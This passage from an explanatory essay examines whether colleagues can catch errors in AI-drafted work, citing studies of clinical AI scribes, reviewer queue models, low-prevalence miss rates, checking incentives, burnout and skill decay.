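Today's agents may review better than those in the data, which ends in November 2025, but they could still overlook the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, more than four in five of the agent-written pull requests with an AI review had one from the same product that wrote the code. If that product misread the requirements when writing the code, it may well misread them again when reviewing it, and a core contributor who relies on its approval has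 no independent check.

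## Who does the checking in hospitals?

In hospitals, several people use the same piece of work in turn, and each can catch earlier errors by comparing it with different evidence. After a doctor writes a note and orders a drug, a pharmacist compares the order with the patient's other medicines, and a nurse checks it again before giving the dose. A therapist reads the note to plan exercises, and a senior doctor may review both the note and the order on the next ward round.

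Many clinical notes now start with an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) quotes Australian safety guidance saying that responsibility for the note "remains with the clinician". The signature is therefore a required check. Colleagues who read the note later have less reason to doubt it because a clinician has already vouched for it.

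### One wrong drug on its way to the ward

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation the patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but a scribe's note listed nifedipine instead, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The study involved no real patients. But suppose a doctor had signed such a note, and the patient came into hospital for an operation three months later:

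1. The admitting doctor copies the list of medicines from the old note and orders nifedipine.
2. A pharmacist compares the order with the prescriptions the patient has collected, finds no nifedipine and queries it.
3. If no pharmacist gets to the chart in time, a nurse brings the tablet to the patient, who says she has never taken it.
4. If the patient is too drowsy to answer, a senior doctor may still wonder why someone with normal blood pressure is on the drug.

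Because these people rely on different evidence, they are less likely to miss the same errors. Even so, staff in the Australian audits missed most errors.

All of them could miss the ibuprofen that was left off the chart. Shops sell it without a prescription, so the pharmacist's records may not show it, and nobody queries a tablet that isn't listed. The omission matters before an operation because ibuprofen can increase bleeding. To find it, someone has to ask the patient which medicines she buys for herself.

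Even after the doctor catches the nifedipine and cancels the order, the old note still lists the drug, and someone else may copy it next year. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) warns that small errors in a signed note can spread this way into medication lists, referrals, billing codes and other AI tools.

The pharmacist and the nurse in this example formally reviewed the order, but not the note it came from. Colleagues can also catch errors by chance, in notes nobody asked them to check. In another of the audit's consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note read "Thumb spica applied" (a spica is a type of splint). A hand therapist who later met that patient would see the wrist brace and know the note was wrong.

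### How often are AI-drafted notes wrong?

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. They produced 7,545 notes with it and assessed 356 of the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 19 of the assessed drafts (5.3%) had at least one error that posed a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected. In one case, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained an error that serious.

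Physicians in the pilot also left 14.9% of notes unedited, which Bala treats as a sign of fading vigilance. That may be true of some physicians, but the figure doesn't show it. It comes from a different set of 960 notes, and nobody knows how many of the unedited ones contained a serious error. The physicians also found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, so a careful reader would often have had nothing to correct. But editing habits varied widely, from one physician who changed 1.9% of the words on average to another who changed 69.3%.

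Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the resulting notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The raters scored qualities such as thoroughness and organisation, so the results don't give an error rate. Raters can also disagree badly on this kind of scale. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two raters' scores were almost unrelated. And the researchers compared unedited AI drafts with finished human notes, whereas doctors are supposed to edit a draft before signing it.

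Fox and colleagues tried to count errors directly. Their three scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, some recorded with actors as patients and some written by the researchers. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and discarded the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. After this, 618 errors remained, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 remaining errors in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

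That 31.3% depends on how strict the reviewer is. The researchers told the models to reject any error they could reasonably argue against. When they reviewed 115 of the notes again and asked one model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which some have in practice. Excluding the invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have prevented, the 31.3% falls to 24.8%. Fox works at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI output, but the study tested none of its products and the team published its full method.

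The 5.3% from UC Davis and the 31.3% from the audit conflict less than they seem to. An error counted towards the 5.3% only if the UC Davis physicians noticed it and considered it dangerous. Omissions of any severity appeared in similar shares of notes, 18% at UC Davis and 15.4% in the audit.

Doctors who use scribes every day also report frequent errors. For *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease and colleagues (2026) surveyed British general practitioners, including 141 who used a scribe. Among the scribe users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation, though about half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found wrong drug names and diagnoses that had reached NHS records.

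### Why omissions get past the author

The doctor who held the consultation is often the best person to notice what a note leaves out. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at UCI Health, the hospital system of the University of California, Irvine. Twenty-five said they edited drafts to make them more complete or more precise for their specialty. One mostly added symptoms the patient had denied having, because the AI scribe tended to leave those out.

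But memory can also keep a doctor from noticing an omission, because a doctor who remembers the patient mentioning breathlessness can follow the note without the word. Memory fades, too. The UC Davis physicians typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments came more than 21 hours after it.

A later reader has no memory of the consultation, which sometimes helps them notice an error. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the scribe's note included the advice but left out the diagnosis. The same scribe omitted a stated diagnosis in 22 consultations. The advice makes sense to the doctor who signs the note, but a colleague who sees the patient a week later finds no reason given for the plan and may ask about it.

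Other omissions leave nothing in the note that looks wrong. Sorin and Klang point out that if breathlessness is missing from the note, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. It may come up again only because the patient repeats it or a physiotherapist sees her struggling on the stairs. By then it looks like a new symptom, so nobody records an error in the old note. Scribes also write longer notes than clinicians do, according to a review reported by Medical Economics (2026), so later readers may have more to read.

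An audio recording misses some information, such as the label on a medicine box that the patient holds up. In simulated medication histories, adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with sound alone, but wrong entries remained. Menz and colleagues, in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, found 10 omissions and 36 wrong entries among 2,160 items. In one case, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

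AI models don't yet make up for what a note's author overlooks. In tests that Fox and colleagues describe, models could usually tell a clean note from one with added or altered content, scoring 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. For missing content, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63. With a specially designed prompt, AI flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones.

### Who carries the extra work?

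*Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews 15 reports, covering 12 deployments, on the work that remains after hospitals bring in AI for documentation, scheduling and similar tasks.

| Deployment | Work people did | Who carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, nursing handovers | Reviewing, correcting and confirming drafts | Nurses, hospital finance |
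| Britain, digital command centre | Adapting to the system, improving data quality | Staff, IT and data teams, managers |
| UW Health (US), AI scribe | Training, review, fixing problems | Clinicians, IT and data teams, managers, vendor |
| UCI Health (US), AI scribes | Editing drafts | Clinicians |
| Germany, writing assistant | Senior review and revisions | Clinicians |
| England, AI scribes | Building templates, checking, copying text, adapting speech | Staff, IT and data teams, managers, vendor |
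| Southeast Asia, information chatbot | Updating content, approvals, training | Staff, IT and data teams, managers, vendor |
| Israel, on-call rotas | Reviewing and adjusting rotas | Chief residents, scheduling team |
| New York, AI scribe | Training, connecting systems | Clinicians, a mixed project team |
| Japan, discharge summaries | Verifying and correcting drafts | Therapists |
| China, equipment maintenance | Recording and deciding on recommendations | Clinical engineers |
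| Shanghai, outpatient test orders | Checking and approving orders | Physicians |

Work remained in all 12 deployments because Wang and Wang included a deployment only if a report described such work and showed who did it. The table therefore can't show how common the problem is. Some of the work also isn't new, since doctors would approve test orders with or without AI.

The cases show that people who gain little from the tool can end up doing the work. In the Southeast Asian hospital, department representatives updated the chatbot's content on top of their usual jobs. The hospital dropped the chatbot after 14 months, following a review prompted by low use and overlap with other systems. In England, scribes that weren't connected to the record system were easier to start using, but clinicians had to copy the text into it by hand.

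Most of the people in the table were checking output they had to use themselves. Only the German case clearly involves checking a colleague's AI-supported text, which senior doctors did in a formal review.

Nurses give similar accounts of checking the AI they use. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, interviewed 34 nurses in China. The nurses cross-checked chatbot answers against their own experience and dealt with false alarms from systems that predict when a patient will get worse. One said that AI hadn't reduced nurses' responsibilities, and that they had "gained the added duty of monitoring AI for malfunctions". Nurses also had to correct false information that patients and relatives had got from chatbots outside the hospital, although nobody had assigned them this work. They also described benefits, including much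 faster paperwork and earlier warnings about patients. The researchers didn't ask about errors in colleagues' AI-drafted notes.

### Counting edits at UCI Health

The review's most detailed figures on correction come from a second study at UCI Health. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. They counted 1,804 edits: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. That is about nine per note, but the sample included only edited notes, so the average for all notes is presumably lower.

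They then grouped neighbouring edits into 713 passages and classified each by topic. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medicines in 27.3%.

Wang and Wang warn against using the number of edits to estimate hours of work, because nobody timed the edits. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". Typing that takes seconds, but finding the right dose may mean opening the patient's record. Turning a long paragraph into a list produces far more edits and may need less thought. Reading through a correct draft also takes time but produces no edits.

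Many edits aren't corrections. Clinicians changed "pain" to "myalgia", the medical term for muscle pain, and "due to" to "likely due to". Interviewees told Guo and colleagues that billing rules and legal risk were also reasons to edit. Some edits fixed serious mistakes. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, and another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy that took place when a nurse came into the room.

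### Where AI saved work

Three hospitals in Taiwan introduced a language model that drafts nursing handovers, the notes nurses use to pass patients from one shift to the next. Nurses still had to inspect, correct and confirm each draft, but the hospitals together saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month, according to Wang and Wang's summary of *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Running the model cost US$1,871 to US$2,464 a month, or very roughly $2 to $5 for each hour saved.

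Chen and colleagues put a value on those hours but didn't count it as money saved, since a hospital's spending falls only if it pays for less overtime or fewer staff. Nurses can still use the time for patients. The estimate covers only the time spent writing handovers, so it wouldn't include extra time the next shift spent sorting out a mistake.

*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether AI shifts work to senior colleagues. At the university eye hospital in Freiburg, Germany, the researchers followed 11 clinicians who chose to use an AI writing assistant and 17 who didn't. The assistant used the patient's record to suggest text for the conclusions of discharge letters. Senior physicians checked the letters, and the researchers counted the revisions these physicians required.

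Wang and Wang report no significant difference between the groups in how the number of revisions changed. The study covered 12 months, including a four-month baseline. The AI users also became more efficient. If the assistant had saved them time by leaving more errors for senior physicians to catch, revisions should have risen. This is the best evidence here that AI can save time without creating more work for senior staff. The assistant may have done well partly because its developers had trained it on 80,000 of the hospital's own records.

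The study was small, though, and the clinicians chose their own groups, so it could have missed a moderate increase. It also counted only the problems that the senior physicians found. If fluent AI text had made them read less carefully, the number of revisions could have stayed the same while more errors went unnoticed.

Results were also favourable for scheduling software in the Israeli hospital, where on-call rotas were fairer and came out earlier, although chief residents still had to review them. The study had ties to the vendor, and there were no logs of how much the residents had changed the rotas.

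### The catch that nobody planned

None of these studies counted how often a colleague found an error in a signed, AI-drafted note. The UC Davis physicians assessed their own drafts, the UCI Health researchers compared drafts with final versions, and the German seniors were assigned to check. Fox and colleagues say they also didn't measure what the signing clinician would catch. Sorin and Klang call for research that follows errors from the visit into later notes, referrals and orders, and records whether anyone corrected them.

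Until someone does that research, it would be unwise to assume that colleagues catch what a note's author misses. Sometimes only the author can know that a note is wrong. In one telephone consultation in the audit, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe's note still included a physical examination describing the patient's rash. A dermatologist reading it later would have no reason to doubt that the examination had taken place.

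Hospitals collect some reports of scribe errors, but mainly from the people who use the scribes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco had typed into a scribe app. The physicians left 467 comments across 50,123 consultations, and 415 of the 470 physicians never left one. Medication errors made up 18.5% of the comments about safety.

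The researchers note that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. If serious errors had been as common as at UC Davis, about 2,700 drafts (5.3%) would have contained one, nearly six times the total number of comments. The comment box was also inside the scribe app, so a pharmacist who found the wrong drug in a signed note would normally have been unable to comment.

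## Can the people who check keep up with the volume?

An analyst with an AI model can write several reports in the time one used to take, but the colleague who receives them reads no faster than before. Even if she is good at finding errors, she may run out of time, lose concentration or stop seeing a reason to look.

### How a small increase can swamp a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer can check 10 items a day. When 6 arrive each day, the reviewer finishes an average item a quarter of a day after it arrives. When 9 arrive, it takes a full day, although the reviewer still has almost an hour to spare. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time in days is

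1 ÷ (items the reviewer can check per day − items that arrive per day).

| Items arriving per day | Reviewer's time in use | Average time until checked | Average number waiting or in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.25 days | 1.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | grows without end | grows without end |

A queue forms even when the number of drafts is well below the limit, because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer may have nothing to do on a quiet morning but can't save that time for an afternoon when five drafts arrive together. The formula assumes a single reviewer, drafts that arrive at random and checks that vary a lot in length. If every check took the same time, the average turnaround at 9 drafts a day would be 0.55 days instead of 1. At 10 or more a day, the backlog would still grow without end.

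An informal checker reaches her limit much sooner because she has her own job to do. If the senior colleague can spare 100 minutes a day and each report takes her 25, she can check four a day. By the same formula, a report would take an average of one day to come back if three arrived each day, and two days if 3.5 did. Because this work isn't scheduled, others are unlikely to notice how close she is to her limit.

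AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a team that handles some tasks by hand and others with AI. One possible cause is uneven checking times. Say eight tasks arrive in an eight-hour day, and each takes 48 minutes by hand. With AI, nine in ten take only 20 minutes to check, but one in ten has a problem that takes four hours to sort out, and the easy drafts that arrive during those hours have to wait. The average time per task falls from 48 minutes to 42, but the average wait before anyone starts on a task rises from 96 minutes to 170, according to the standard formula for such queues.

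Missed errors add to the queue when they come back as rework. In the first example, if one in ten items returns for another check, 9 new items a day become 10 checks a day, and the reviewer can no longer keep up.

The backlog may never become visible, though. In the *Queue & AI* model, a reviewer with scarce attention does best by checking less, which means passing more low- and medium-risk drafts unchecked and spending less time even on the risky ones. The queue stays manageable, but more errors escape. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead analyses a fixed cap on the hours of review in each period. A cap protects reviewers from overload but doesn't limit the backlog, so people may wait longer and longer for a decision.

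Some reviewers already let drafts through because they can't cope with the volume, according to *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington. They drew on an industry panel they held for business students and on conversations with organisations. They describe "content creators" who can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on subjects they don't know, and experts who then spend hours correcting it. Tate and Yang write that creators used to do about 80% of the work and reviewers 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. In the organisations they spoke with, overloaded experts burned out and often left.

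Tate and Yang don't say how many people they spoke with or how they arrived at the percentages, so their account is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The split could also have reversed without each report taking longer to review. Suppose a report used to take the creator eight hours and the reviewer two. If the creator now needs only half an hour, the reviewer's two hours make up 80% of the total. The overload comes from the number of reports, because a creator who spends eight hours drafting can now produce 16, which take 32 hours to review.

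### Why people miss rare errors

Even with enough time, people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

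*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) looked for the same effect in a breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12% of the cancers.

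Most of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic could be seen. In the later session, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But as Evans and colleagues point out, radiologists would probably be more motivated when they believed the patients were real, which should have made the clinic's results better.

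*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from everything else about as well as when they were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Similarly, a colleague who has just read 200 correct drafts may explain away an odd figure that she would have looked up if every second draft had been wrong. She will usually be right, so the habit is hard to break.

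The effect was not significantly smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices. The average effect is probably overestimated, because small studies reported larger effects, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. In most of the experiments on rare targets, 2–5% of cases contained a target. At UC Davis, a similar share of AI-scribe drafts, 5.3%, contained a potentially serious error.

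Immediate feedback on every case made people even more reluctant to report a target, presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In the programming experiment, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, but they had just learned that they were missing defects. Someone who checks a reliable AI model mostly learns that the draft was fine.

The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to office work, because the participants were searching images, while someone checking a colleague's report can also notice that one figure contradicts another. The effect probably carries over, though, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found it in drivers looking for road hazards.

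A more accurate model can still leave fewer errors in the finished work, even if the checker misses a larger share of them. If Wolfe's rates applied to 1,000 drafts, a checker would miss 16 of 100 errors when 10% of the drafts had one, and 3 of 10 when only 1% did. The danger is that a manager will assume she still misses only 16%, and so expect one or two errors to get through instead of three.

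When errors are rare, two readers can also be more likely to miss the same ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who work with similarly rare events can develop the same bias.

### Does the extra work wear people out?

In *From Gains to Strains*, Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026) surveyed developers about burnout, the exhaustion and cynicism that follow prolonged stress. They recruited through 56 open-source communities and kept 442 of 688 responses. Their model relates burnout to job demands (workload and pressure to use AI), job resources (autonomy and support for learning AI), and how positive developers felt about AI.

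| Factor | Association with burnout |
|---|---|
| Higher job demands | +0.40 |
| More job resources | −0.36 |
| More positive view of AI | −0.25 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Someone whose job demands were one standard deviation higher scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on burnout, if the other two factors were equal. Together, the three factors accounted for about 40% of the variation in burnout.

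Feng and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that adopting AI increases burnout by raising job demands. They surveyed people only once, and the burnout model doesn't include how much anyone used AI. Workload contributed more to the result than pressure to use AI did, and statements such as "My job requires me to work harder" could describe any busy job. One of the four burnout statements was also about having a manageable workload, so some of the association between job demands and burnout comes from overlap between the two measures.

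Burnout also had no significant link to experience, so the survey provides no evidence that senior developers are worse off. The survey had no question about how much of their colleagues' AI output people reviewed, but some respondents mentioned it in comments. One spent longer reviewing a piece of documentation than its author spent writing it. Another said coworkers were "accidentally but carelessly" sabotaging the team by creating more work.

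Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI changed people's working days. Ye spent eight months observing staff at a 200-person American technology company and interviewed more than 40 people. She told interviewer Laura Counts that staff took on tasks that someone else would once have done, sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, and kept several AI tasks running at once. The company offered AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*.

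People often enjoyed the work while doing it, but looking back, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Ye warned that constant switching and too little rest can impair judgment and lead to more errors. The research is still in progress and covers one company, without a comparison group, so it can't show how typical these changes are.

The most important finding for informal checkers is probably that people took on other people's tasks. A marketer who uses AI to write code is poorly equipped to check it, so a developer will likely have to. That developer may also be running several AI tasks and working through lunch.

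Most AI users don't report severe strain. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about "brain fry", mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Among AI users, 14% said they had ever had it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents were most at risk. Using AI to replace routine tasks could reduce brain fry. The question covered both using and overseeing AI, so the 14% doesn't show how many people are tired from checking.

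### Why rare errors are expensive to look for

People also need a reason to check, and that reason gets weaker as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their argument, the less often AI fails, the more a company has to pay people to keep looking for its errors.

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $5 worth of effort and always finds an error if there is one. The company can't see whether she really checked, so it pays her a bonus for each error she finds. Checking is worth her while only if

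error rate × bonus ≥ $5.

If 5% of drafts have an error, the bonus must be at least $100. If only 0.5% do, it must be at least $1,000. If her checks catch only half the errors, both amounts double.

The company's average cost stays at $5 per draft in this example, whether it pays $100 for one draft in 20 or $1,000 for one draft in 200. The cost rises sharply if the company can tell whether the finished work is correct but not whether the AI or the reviewer got it right, because it then has to pay the reviewer for every correct draft. Each payment still has to be $100 or $1,000, since her check still makes a difference in only 5% or 0.5% of cases.

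Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. With a fixed reward for each correct result, the average payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1 ÷ error rate. More complicated schemes that reward only the accuracy of the finished work may slow this growth, but they can't stop it.

Paying for errors found avoids this, but it requires a record of who found what, and few workplaces keep one. Such payments can also encourage people to invent errors, as the curl project learned from its bug bounty. A reviewer who earns $1,000 about once in 200 checks may also go months without a bonus, even if she checks everything properly.

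Sometimes the check isn't worth $5 to the company either. At an error rate of 0.5%, the check pays for itself only if a missed error would cost more than $1,000. The company's and the reviewer's interests conflict when an error would cost the company $50,000 but the reviewer nothing, because the reviewer then has little to gain from a check that is worth a lot to the company.

Informal checkers usually get no bonus, but an error may damage their own work. Suppose a wrong figure would cause the senior colleague eight hours of rework, and she can rule it out in five minutes. The check saves her time on average if more than about 1% of drafts have such an error. If a better model brings the rate below that, the check takes more time than it saves her. It also saves her no time if the error would harm only a client.

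This argument leaves out pride in one's work, fear of blame and concern for the client, all of which make people check without extra pay. The Wharton article argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the model doesn't prove it, because it assumes people weigh only pay against effort.

Experiments suggest that people make less effort when AI seems reliable. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed résumés. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert. But people who make less effort don't always trust the AI blindly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people also made less effort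 when the AI was confident. They gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses to encourage harder thinking, adjusted to the situation, improved the joint results of people and AI. But the bonuses also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks. A company that pays for more careful checking may therefore need more reviewers to get through the same number of drafts.

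### When better AI lightens the load

Fewer errors also mean less checking and repair. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a sensible person would check a draft. In the main example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if the checker misses it. If 10% of drafts have an error, the best length for each check is about 12 minutes. At 1%, less than a minute is enough, and below about 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time.

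As the AI improves, the checker in this model saves time but doesn't produce better work. She checks less, so about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, whether the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts or 1%. Someone with a long queue would welcome the saved time, but the model counts only the time spent searching for errors. A colleague who needs to use a 40-page report still has to read it.

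She also has to know how often the AI is wrong. If she thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%, she saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Once someone has dealt with those errors, the loss is about 34 minutes per draft. Lijo saw a similar pattern when an AI reviewer checked short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

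Recipients rarely know the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

AI can save time even after review, though much less than its drafting speed suggests. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts worked an estimated 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast with GPT-5, counting the time to review every answer and redo the ones that failed. This saved them 11–28% of their time. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models need less repair. But Lijo calculates that even a perfect model could make the work at most 3.6 times as fast if the experts reviewed every answer as they did for GPT-5.

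Some people who check AI output as part of their job also save time overall, as the Taiwanese nurses did with their handovers. But experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date.

A company can also save time overall while its checkers lose it. In another of Lijo's examples, AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks. If five analysts each send the senior colleague 100 such drafts in a quarter, together they save 150 hours. At two hours each, about what BetterUp's respondents reported for a case of workslop, the 15 extra errors take up 30 hours of her time. Five minutes of extra checking on each of the 500 drafts takes another 42 hours. The company is still 78 hours ahead, but she has lost 72 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

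## Will there be enough experienced people to check in future?

The senior colleague in the invented case spotted the wrong figure because she had dealt with returns for nine years. Suppose she spent the first few of those years compiling the quarterly report by hand. The analyst now gets the same report from a model, and may reach year nine without learning what returns normally cost. The worry about future checkers applies this to whole professions:

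1. Checking AI output well takes expertise.
2. People gain and keep expertise by doing the work themselves.
3. AI is taking over work that beginners used to do.
4. Fewer people will therefore become experts, and good checkers will grow scarce.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes much of the same argument about AI agents, and adds that people who already have the expertise may lose it.

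There is decent evidence that expertise helps people catch AI errors. For example, when an AI suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as beginners. The rest of the argument is less certain.

### Do experts lose skills when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. All the doctors had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had the software on some days but not others, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

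The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the AI software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

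*Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of skill loss in clinicians. The colonoscopy study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. In the second period, the doctors also did only some of their colonoscopies without AI, and those patients may have differed from the ones examined with AI.

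A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

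| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with over 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the software. Their apparent partial gain afterwards, to 36.3%, mostly reflects who did the examinations. The three of the seven who had found the fewest polyps at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

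The trial makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, which could explain why the two results differ. The Polish doctors' decline may therefore have been a lapse in attention that ends some time after doctors stop using AI. But most workplaces that adopt AI will keep it, so their staff would be in the Polish doctors' position.

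Knowledge can disappear over a longer period. Scientific American describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost it. The company found out only after a client noticed errors in reports the team had prepared by hand, according to the University of Queensland's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024). It had to pay the software provider to fix the errors. The software followed fixed rules and wasn't AI, but the case shows a danger for informal checking. The accountants had all relied on the same software, so they had no colleague who still knew how to do those tasks.

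Unused mental skills also seem to fade faster than physical ones. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) puts the rate at about double, based on a meta-analysis of 53 studies. But someone who reads and corrects AI drafts still gets some practice, so their skills probably fade more slowly than unused ones.

James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business have built a mathematical model of this process, which Shumsky and Taylor explain in the school's podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. In the model, a worker can engage with the AI's output or pass it on unread. Engaging takes effort but maintains skill, which otherwise fades, especially in complex tasks. Losing skill becomes a problem when the AI is right often enough that people stop checking its work but still makes mistakes that someone should catch. If the AI is predictably bad, people keep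 checking and stay skilled, and if it is perfect, losing the skill does little harm.

In the model, a better AI can reduce a company's profits in that middle range, because the company has to pay more to keep people engaged. Making a skill easier to relearn can also make people less vigilant, since they expect to catch up later. For complex work, the model predicts that companies tend to end up with either non-experts who mostly rely on AI or experts who stay fully engaged.

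These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that pay is the only way to keep people engaged. Still, they suggest that a company could lose its expertise without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Do beginners learn less when AI does the work?

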